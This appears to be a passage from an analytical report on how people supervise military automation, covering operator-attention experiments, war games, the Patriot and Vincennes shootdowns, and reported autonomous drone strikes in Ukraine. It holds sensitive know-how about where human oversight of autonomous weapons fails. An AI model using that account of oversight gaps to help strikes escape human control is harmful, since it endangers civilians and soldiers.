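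The eight best performers coped in different ways. The winner, a 19-year-old student with no military experience, gave the mission her full attention 75 per cent of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, often with his back to the screen, but turned round to check the mission about 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with, who looked at a project on her laptop when he checked his mission, was not among the top eight. Three of the eight gave the mission their full attention less of the time than the average participant did, one of them only 17 per cent of the time.

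The runner-up's method makes sense in terms of Page's test, which works better with frequent checks. Forty-two checks an hour, or one every 86 seconds, is frequent enough to detect the refugee column, but it would work less well for a change that is visible only while it happens.

Participants who kept themselves busier with extra work found and destroyed targets faster, but tracked them less well, which Hart attributes to their interrupting the automatic tracking. They also answered the command centre's questions less accurately (ρ = −0.50). These are correlations, so the extra work may not have caused the wrong answers. The pattern is still worrying, because a bored operator who stays alert by improving the search may be slower to take in a message that the search is no longer needed.

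### Improving the schedule and striking cancelled targets

Busy operators can also spend their attention on the wrong thing. In the mid-2000s, Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, gave 12 people with drone, military or pilot experience, some of them on active duty, command of four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones started with a complete plan that fixed a time window for each strike. The operator could ask for a later window, and headquarters almost always granted requests made at least 15 minutes ahead but never granted last-moment ones.

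Three people used each of four versions of the software:

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed times and next actions in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the timing |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it |

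Each participant completed one session with 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or a drone failure, and another with 13. In the busier session, users of the active version scored significantly lower than everyone else, even those with only a table. They kept asking to postpone strikes to smooth out busy periods that might never come. The software highlighted a possible busy period 15 minutes away the same way as a likely one in the next five minutes, and operators under pressure treated the two as equally probable. Each suggestion also dealt with only one drone, so accepting it could create a new clash later.

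These operators worked hard on the mission's timetable. An orderly timetable is only a measure of performance, and a tool that focuses operators on it distracts them from reasons to abandon a strike.

Occasionally during the experiment, a chat message announced that headquarters had removed a target from the orders, so striking it no longer served a purpose. This closely resembles the ceasefire in the captain's case. Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones (p = .034). Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busier session and two in the quieter one, so the error rates were about one in five and one in 24. The true rates may be higher, because some operators never got a drone to the cancelled target.

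Cummings and Mitchell suspected automation bias in the super-active group. Its members tended to do best on questions about what was currently happening, probably because they had more time to watch, but they let the software fire at more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups did. Users of the manual version also fired at more cancelled targets than those two groups, and automation bias can't explain their errors because they had to order every shot themselves. With three people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant, and all of them may be due to chance.

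A stronger argument against the super-active version is that if the operator does nothing, the strike goes ahead after a warning of up to 30 seconds, whereas in the manual version an operator who is too busy to act misses the strike. Overloaded operators do neglect some of their drones. One participant who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three targets, while another who tried to manage all four missed six and left a drone circling for almost five minutes. Concentrating on a few drones was the better strategy in this game, but it is dangerous if the neglected drones can fire without approval. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that letting drones act unless someone objects may be unacceptable for weapons, though it could suit reconnaissance.

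### Taking over from a machine and taking its advice

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a program, from none to full automation, until the program stopped working. People who had been using full automation then took longer to decide on their own than people who had worked without it. They had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris called this being "out of the loop" and thought the main cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching a machine solve it.

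Their explanation helps reconcile the MIT results. Automation seems to free operators' attention to notice changes when they use the time to make decisions about the mission's goals, as users of the multi-objective planner did, and when their workload is moderate. It seems to make them notice changes later when they have nothing to decide for hours, or when the software directs their spare attention to details of the existing plan. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm because it rests largely on the relabelling result from one small experiment.

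Unlike a program that stops working, a planner with an outdated objective keeps producing plans, so the person has no signal to take over. The extra seconds that Endsley and Kiris measured would add to the time it took to notice that anything had changed.

People can also stay involved and still rely too much on the machine's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more prone to automation bias, although the study tested members of the public and compared existing differences in knowledge rather than the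 effects of training.

In two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, participants in a simulated drone mission judged whether people in images were enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, which made their decisions considerably less accurate. They gave too much weight to an adviser they had no good reason to think reliable, although it was sensible to reconsider because the images were hard to judge.

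A captain also needs to be willing to change their mind when an objective has gone out of date. If software reported that the carriers' engines were cold, the captain would be right to take the report seriously and hold off the attack. The greater danger is software that confirms the captain's view because it uses the same sixteen-hour-old report. This looks like a second opinion but adds no new information. Neither of the 2024 studies tested advice that had become wrong since someone entered the data.

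Military training may make people more sceptical of such advice, but the Navy personnel answered the chat first despite repeated instructions not to, so there is little reason to rely on that.

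## War games and field trials with autonomous forces

In the laboratory experiments, one person sat in front of a simulated map. A real commander has a staff, superiors, an enemy who is also making decisions, and machines that break down. War games and field trials come closer to those conditions. In a war game, people play the sides in an invented conflict and umpires determine the results of their moves. In a field trial, a team runs a mission with real robots in a mock town, or an existing staff tries new software on a practice problem.

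### A crisis at machine speed

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues that drew on a war game. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team wanted to know whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

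In the war game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Wong said the machines escalated in ways the people had not expected and could not manage. The players had some control over this because they could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, but they also used those settings to signal resolve to the other side.

A government that gives its forces more autonomy in order to look determined also removes some of the people who might have noticed that the crisis had changed. If reducing the autonomy would look like weakness, the government may keep it high after the reason for it has gone.

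The researchers had speculated that robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much. Then the fighting in the game killed people, and "it was a different game after that", as Wong put it. Any instruction a player had given on the assumption that only machines would be lost was now out of date.

RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that one side wants to calm things down. This is a plausible judgement about deterrence, not something RAND observed in the game. If an enemy column turns round and leaves, a general may see an offer to stop fighting, while a targeting program may register only vehicles with their weaker rear armour showing. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, reports a similar warning from other researchers that autonomous systems may tend to exploit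 a tactical shift and miss the signal in it.

A single game can show that a chain of events is possible, and roughly how people get drawn into it. It can't show how often that would happen, since a more cautious player might have kept everyone alive. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, argues that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how the players reach their decisions. To learn about causes, researchers need many games that differ in one respect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that the institute designed as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Researchers could vary the speed of the machines in the same way.

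Running more of these games would not show how commanders respond to real deaths. Wong's players felt tensions rise when the first people died, but they knew the deaths were imaginary. Real losses might make a commander quicker to question a mission, or more determined to finish it to justify them.

### One commander and a hundred robots

In a programme called OFFSET, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used real machines to test how people command a large force. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. In November 2021, in a mock town at the Fort Campbell army base, two commanders took turns directing a swarm of up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles.

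The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Nobody could steer so many vehicles, so the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked nearby robots with the right equipment. In an Oregon State University account of the trials, Adams compares this to a quarterback calling a play.

A chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and surroundings. A program used these data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale on which 60 or more is overload. The estimates often reached overload, but only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable ones were in that range, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

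That is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the commanders would have noticed a change. Noticing depends most on watching a crowded display, and the team could not measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker. They used an average from a model of a different task instead. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so they were probably much better at the job than a newly trained officer. Commanders with a comfortable workload can also lose awareness, as Hart's participants did when they got bored and stopped watching.

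According to ZME Science, a popular science site, the commander was often overloaded when creating new tactics or reconsidering assignments, and the overload depended less on the number of robots. If so, the timing of the overload may matter more than the total, because a commander has the least attention to spare just after something has changed and is then most likely to miss a second change.

The commander also had help from people who swapped batteries, watched for accidents and ran the computer that passed on orders, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages. In another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan during the mission but did not directly command the robots. This arrangement leaves the commander freer to ask whether the plan still makes sense, but the commander must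 then explain the answer to someone else.

In the system that Adams and colleagues tested, the mission plan had phases in which the robots first gathered information, then looked for an important target, then secured it. The commander could hold back each phase until conditions seemed suitable. This could help with outdated objectives because, as with a short time limit on a munition, someone has to decide again before the mission goes further.

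But the trial made targets easy to identify. DARPA had put printed tags around the town to stand for civilians, enemies, bombs and so on, and a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table. This meant that something tagged as an enemy could not turn out to be an empty carrier under a tree.

### Why search operators stepped in

Every OFFSET trial had a commander, so the trials can't show what the commander added. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined this in 16 search missions. The first four were hour-long runs in caves, and operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. This made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed an operator at all.

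For the other 12 missions, the researchers built three courses at a test site in Brisbane and hid 16 objects in each, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. Two expert operators each ran every course twice, for 30 minutes at a time, with three or four robots. In the first run they could redirect or drive the robots. In the second they could only confirm what the robots had found, which still required a person because the detectors raised so many false alarms.

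| | Operator could step in | Robots on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| From detection to the operator looking at it | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From looking to reporting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of runs, in which an added obstacle left a gap that the robots struggled to pass on their own. The unassisted robots found 7 objects and the assisted team found 14. Scores on the other courses were close. An operator seems to have helped little on routine searches but a great deal when the robots' software could not handle the terrain.

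The third row of the table is a rare measurement of part of the detection delay. Operators who were also directing robots took about 50% longer to look at what the robots had found. Some waits were much longer than the average. In the first mission, a robot took 43 seconds to detect the mannequin that represented a survivor, but the operator did not look at the picture until almost 11 minutes into the run and reported it three minutes after that.

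Steering the robots may not explain the whole difference. The run without steering always came second, on a course where the operator had already seen many of the objects, which alone could have made the checks faster. Robinson and colleagues also point out that they had not asked operators to keep these times short.

In interviews, the operators said they stepped in to save time, to send robots to promising areas and to get them through narrow gaps or over rough ground. One operator also attributed his urge to intervene partly to a bad mood, and the other mentioned "panic" as time ran out. In one mission, the operator realised only near the end that he had missed an entire branch of the course. He rushed a robot there but could not finish searching the branch. The robots working alone also left parts of a course unexplored, and an operator who was not allowed to help could see those parts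 on the map.

All of these reasons concern how to search. Finding objects remained the goal in all 16 missions, so none of the interventions happened because the search had lost its purpose.

Watching the robots work alone made the operators trust them more. One concluded it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". This is good advice for a search with a fixed goal, and the operators recalled an earlier run in which they had taken control needlessly and rolled the robots over. But an operator who learns this advice in such a search may also follow it on missions where the goal can stop being valid. The captain's decoys would give such an operator no clear-cut reason to intervene, because the munition would be performing its assigned task well.

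### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI at an earlier stage, when a staff decides how to attack. In 2025 it held three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Crews who direct air battles solved problems with and without software that companies and an Air Force team had written for the trials.

In the first trial, the software made planning about seven times faster with no more mistakes than people make, according to the Air Force in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In the second, the software had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, as in an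 example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, where the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly allowing for the weather.

The official account, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable and put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if people's plans were often unworkable too, as the third trial suggests. Henley (2026), in the Air Force release *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. This compares the best software with typical people, and Henley does not explain who judged the plans or by what standard. Still,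 the gap is so wide that a fairer comparison would probably also favour the software.

Checking this many plans is a new problem. In the second trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The U.S. Department of War also mentions a case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid before a correction to the algorithm. If that rate applied to 300 plans, 90 would be invalid, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 50 minutes to check them all. In practice the officer would look at the top few and trust the software's ranking for the rest.

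Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, sees the surplus of plans as an advantage, because a staff that executes only some of its plans keeps other options open. A captain who learns that the enemy company has switched to trucks can change course faster with another plan ready, and may be less reluctant to drop the first one. But someone still has to find out about the trucks. In the second trial, the software started from a target that had already been identified and looked for the best weapon to destroy it. Given the captain's objective, it could have offered 300 plans for destroying three carriers that the enemy company had already left.

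### The missing measurement

None of the published results from the RAND game, OFFSET, the search missions or DASH comes from a test that changed the objective partway through and timed how long people took to notice. This is the most important gap in the evidence on outdated objectives from games and trials. The closest test is still Cummings and Mitchell's study with cancelled targets, in which operators received a message about each cancellation.

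In some trials the mission changed, but the commanders learned of the change before they put on the headset, so the trials did not test whether they would notice it themselves. At Fort Campbell, the aim on 16 November was to put on a show for visitors by launching every working vehicle at once and keeping the swarm busy for half an hour. DARPA also surprised the two OFFSET teams by making them share the town in joint missions.

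In the third DASH trial, the simulation could not fully reproduce the weather, so staff used "white cards" to tell players, for example, that an airfield had closed or that bad weather had caused a delay. Henley does not report how quickly the crews or the software adjusted. The cards also stated the change outright, and a closed airfield affects how to carry out an attack more than whether to attack. An umpire could have used the same method to give the crew a report that undermined the reason for the attack, and left them to work out what it meant.

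Researchers have mostly used recent war games with AI players to study escalation, not whether players notice that an objective no longer fits. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out*, had AI players handle a military crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. Games like this could also help to show how players respond when an objective stops fitting, because researchers can replay them far more often than a game with busy officials. They could withdraw the political aim halfway through a random half of the games and count how many AI players kept pursuing it. This would give a rate, which one game with human players can't provide, but the rate would apply only to those AI models and wouldn't show how long a tired human staff takes to accept that its orders no longer make sense.

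A test of this kind would also have to measure how long it takes to change the mission after someone notices the problem. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran a two-day game called Aquatic Tiger about a near-future conflict over Taiwan, with former military, intelligence and defence officials among the players. It explored the use of long-range autonomous underwater vehicles, which can stay hidden on station for a long time but move slowly and communicate poorly, so commanders can't give them new tasks as quickly as they could an aerial drone. Staff ashore might hear of a ceasefire within a minute and still be unable to send new orders to a vehicle already under water.

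## Autonomous weapons in service and the people who supervise them

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons with live missiles for longer than anyone else, whereas in a trial an umpire decides what the weapons hit. Armies and navies automated air defence early because an incoming missile may leave a crew only a minute to act.

These crews rarely see their targets. A radar follows each object in the sky as a track, a moving point with a position, height and speed. Software compares the track with criteria that people entered beforehand, then labels it. In Patriot, the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, the criteria include the object's flight path and its reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

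Crews using Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, can write rules in advance that combine a tracked object's range, speed, height and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Depending on the mode they choose, the system either waits for an order to fire or automatically fires on anything that meets the rules.

The criteria stand for a threat, as "tracked armoured carrier" does for the captain's munition, and people choose them before anyone has seen the track. If the air traffic differs from what those people had in mind, the icons can be wrong, and the crew has to notice.

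### One minute to decide about a Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, gives enough detail to follow the error from its beginning:

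1. Before the flight, ground crew test the Tornado's IFF equipment, and it works. It later develops a fault, most likely a power failure that triggers no warning in the cockpit.
2. The Patriot battery's communications equipment is still on its way from the United States. The crew can reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and has no wider picture of the airspace. Its computer also lacks the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft use.
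3. The Tornado begins its descent, following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. This flight path happens to meet Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.
4. An icon tells the Patriot crew that such a missile is coming straight at them. They send an IFF signal and get no answer. They have about a minute to decide.
5. They fire in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allow.

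The crew assumed that a friendly aircraft would answer, and that anything matching the criteria was a missile. The second assumption was already doubtful before the Tornado took off, because the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Only the Patriot crew was in a good position to stop the launch. The Tornado's crew could have followed a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but they didn't know theirs had failed. Headquarters might have helped the battery identify the track, but their connection was poor.

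The simplest correction was to wait. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found the crew had followed existing procedures.

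### Two batteries and a command centre

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala in central Iraq. This time more people could have objected. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the official findings, two Patriot batteries mistakenly reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered one of them to prepare to launch. Two interceptors were fired, and one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

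Two reports must have looked like confirmation to the command centre, but batteries with the same kind of radar and the same software can make the same mistake. The case is good evidence that an extra layer of people can pass an error along. However, the published summary of the inquiry does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet, so the case is poor evidence about what anyone could have spotted on the screen.

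### Settings for another war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked beyond the individual crews. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, as it would need to be against heavy missile attacks. But in the 30 days the board examined, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because it probably stopped all nine.

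In 2004 the Army asked its own researchers to explain how this mismatch had developed in Patriot units. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training never covered it. Over about 25 years, the crew's job also changed gradually from operating the system by hand to supervising it. The Army did not update its training and staffing to keep up, and it often gave key positions to inexperienced people.

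According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated. The Army's board of inquiry, as Hawley quotes it, considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

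None of these changes would have appeared as an event on a crew's screen. A crew could have noticed them only by asking what kind of war the settings were for, and it had trained largely on drills in which the settings were right. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions and, in its full report, also asked for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The second recommendation is more relevant to noticing, because a crew that has never met a false missile in training has little reason to look for one.

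### A correct display, misread

More human control would not have prevented the most notorious accident involving Aegis. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, and the Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had recorded the airliner's flight correctly.

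The flight took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17 Iranian time, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian military aircraft. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its radar picked up the airliner almost at once. A sailor checked a list of commercial flights but missed this one. Another read an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft still there.

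At about 10:20 the captain learned that the track might be a threat. The crew sent radio warnings but could not address the flight by name on the civilian frequency, and the airliner did not reply. The captain told superiors he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held fire when it did. In the last minutes, crew members called out that it was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing through about 12,000 feet, as airliners do after take-off.

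At 10:24 the captain authorised the launch, three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the possible threat. The missiles took about 20 seconds to reach the airliner, so in practice anyone who wanted to stop the attack had to do it before the launch.

The large screens in the command centre did not display altitude. To tell whether a track was climbing or descending, an operator had to read its altitude on a small display, remember the number and compare it with the next one. People in the change blindness experiments had the same difficulty. Poor design does not fully explain why the crew reported a descent. Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may also have played a major part, as people fitted what they read to the attack they expected.

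The nearby frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat. This shows that a reasonable officer could reach the right answer from the available evidence, although Carlson's ship was not in a gunfight. A correct judgement is still of little use if it does not reach the person who is about to fire.

The Patriot and Vincennes accidents call for different remedies. The Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down the Tornado because they trusted a wrong icon, and tighter criteria would have helped. The Vincennes crew had correct altitude readings but overrode them because of a mistaken belief about the aircraft. Someone on the ship needed to keep checking the first identification against those readings, which would have been easier if the main screen had shown that the aircraft was climbing.

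### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

Hawley calculates that two of the eleven US Patriot engagements in the 2003 campaign, or 18 per cent, were attacks on friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down about one in every 20,500 friendly flights. With some 60 Patriot units and so many flights, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error was bound to happen at some point.

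These figures are compatible because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. In the same way, most alarms can be false when real changes are rare.

The published figures don't measure how good the crews were at noticing errors, because they omit how often Patriot displayed a false missile and the crew held fire. If that happened 98 times, the crews caught 98 errors out of 100, but if it never happened, they caught none out of two.

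Accident records nearly always have this gap, because a shootdown leads to an inquiry and a correct decision to wait usually doesn't. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, and that both crew members ejected safely. US Central Command acknowledged an investigation the same day. If someone on the Gettysburg had recognised the fighter in time, there would probably have been no announcement and perhaps no written record. Inquiries are therefore good at explaining how supervision can fail, but they can't establish how often it fails or whether it fails more often than it did before automation.

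### What Patriot crews think gets in the way

Interviews can cover the ordinary days that inquiries leave out. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. The operators had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot and the trainers had 13. Each person sorted eight cards, one for each obstacle to good supervision, according to how much harm it could do to a mission. The researchers left out three people's rankings and gave these averages for the rest, with 8 as the worst possible score:

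| Obstacle | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Problems identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

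Soldiers said that an operator might know which setting to change after a message comes in, but not how the change affects the system. They had taught themselves much of what they knew, often during deployments when they had time with the equipment. An operator who understands the system can recognise an odd reading and question it. The Tornado's icon was such a reading, but to question it the crew would have needed to know how broad the criteria behind it were.

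Attentional tunnelling means concentrating on one piece of information and ignoring everything else. The soldiers said it usually begins when an operator can't decide what something means and keeps studying it. The operator then neglects other tasks and responds late. A crowded screen or a lack of confidence makes it worse. Tunnelling complicates the advice to look harder at anything doubtful, because an operator who spends a minute on one strange track may miss a change in another. Some of those interviewed thought that practice with many targets and frequent interruptions largely cured it.

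The third obstacle includes not knowing that another headquarters has information that could change the decision. A phone call may then solve the problem, but only for someone who knows whom to call.

Automation bias ranked near the bottom. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed its consequences so heavily in training that they would not simply accept a firing recommendation. This may be true, since all of them served after 2003 had become a standard lesson. But people with the bias might say the same, and experiments on automation bias give little reason to rely on self-assessment. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about the bias more than others did. Experienced soldiers also connected it with fatigue. Patriot operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch and may lean more on the automation as their attention fades. The Army finds this hard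 to train for, because units rarely watch a screen for that long at home.

The rankings reflect the soldiers' opinions about what could go wrong, not how often each problem occurred. The soldiers ranked only the obstacles on the cards, which Drzymala and colleagues took from earlier research. Their definition of supervisory control includes adapting to changed or novel conditions, but none of the eight cards covered the possibility that the criteria or the orders might no longer suit the war. A crew would have had to go beyond the exercise to name that as the main problem of 2003.

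Surveys about newer military AI are even less direct evidence of how people decide during a mission. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, questioned senior officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support the use of AI-enabled drones without trusting them. Because he asked about imagined missions, his results can't show whether an officer who distrusts a drone would keep checking it or launch it anyway and keep the doubts private.

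### Munitions that search alone

A Patriot crew may have little time to decide, but it is at the console when the missile launches. With some loitering munitions, the last human decision may come hours before the strike. Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, takes off from a ground vehicle, flies to an area and circles there until it detects an enemy radar's signals, then attacks the radar. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes the launch as the last decision a person makes, with no human judgement about the particular target.

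The manufacturer disputed this, telling Saxon in 2015 that a person is always involved in acquiring a target and that its current systems had no such loitering mode. Yet its publicity described Harpy as a "fire and forget" weapon that loiters for many hours and operates autonomously. Forces may also have bought different versions. Without technical documents, an outsider can't tell what the operator of a particular Harpy can see or stop.

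If the publicity is right, the target description is a radio signal, which is probably harder to confuse with something civilian than a vehicle's outline is. But an enemy can set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy, and a radar gives off the same signal after a ceasefire as before it.

Harop, a later munition from the same company, has a camera and a link to an operator, who can break off an attack and send the munition back to circling. With Harop, the captain could act on news of the ceasefire until shortly before impact. The captain could not call off a Harpy that works as advertised, even if the news came in time.

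Operators who have an abort command may still not use it well. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an opinion article by a former Navy fighter pilot, points out that a camera that transmits until impact gives the operator a brief chance to redirect the weapon, for example after realising that the coordinates were wrong. But the operator has to do this under stress, with a great deal of information and very little time. The article concludes that the most meaningful control over an attack is deciding beforehand which targets to hit and under what conditions. This is persuasive for a fixed target such as a building, but a judgement made before launch becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches.

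### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test at the front two years earlier. Ten small drones flew to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator Mode", a setting in which they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no link to anyone after launch and sent back no video (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

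The people who launched the drones learned the result only later, when piloted drones flew over and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If a soldier had tried to surrender or a civilian had walked into the area, nobody on the Ukrainian side could have known in time. Even an officer who learned from another source of a reason to stop the attack could not have called the drones back. The only protection against such changes was the choice of area and time before launch.

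The account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed it, and that Ukraine officially prohibits AI control in the final stage of an attack. Several outlets carried the story, but they relied on the same interview and so don't corroborate it. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company has not repeated the test. Kokhanovskyy had some reason to exaggerate what the drones could do, but less reason to invent the lack of a video link, since that would not appeal to a commander who wants to know what happened.

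The survey of the area afterwards is also weak evidence that the drones chose their targets well. It found two or so dead soldiers and a truck after an attack by ten drones. The published accounts don't cover what the other drones struck, or whether they ignored anyone they should have ignored.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence about a Russian attack on 6 July 2026 is better, though it comes mainly from Ukraine. A small winged Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that AI had controlled the drone, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drones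 also carried small Nvidia computers with stored images of the terrain for navigation, and with code from which the Ukrainians say they identified the kinds of target the drones had learned to recognise.

Investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would pick the exact point to attack, such as a propane tank. But it hit a wall on the way, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, and the wreckage killed the three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that they were sheltering nearby.

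Although the drone probably had no human supervisor, the deaths do not show that its software mistook people for a target, or that its objective had gone out of date, since nobody has published what the operators believed about the place when they launched it. A pilot watching video might have avoided the wall, or might have hit it too, as pilots of ordinary drones sometimes do.

If the investigators are right about the missing antennas, the camera served only the software. The people who launched the drone could not have watched it approach the building, or turned it away if they had learned that civilians were there. More commonly, Meduza explains, an operator chooses the target and software takes over only for the last part of the flight. That operator does look at the target once, shortly before the strike.

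Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of the AI-equipped drones, but the published article does not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The conclusion about that drone therefore rests partly on its resemblance to the others. The investigators learned much of what they did through luck, because some of the drones failed to explode and the computer they examined was not encrypted. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video behind. If such a drone explodes as intended, even the force that launched it may be unable to tell whether the target still matched the one its commander had in mind.

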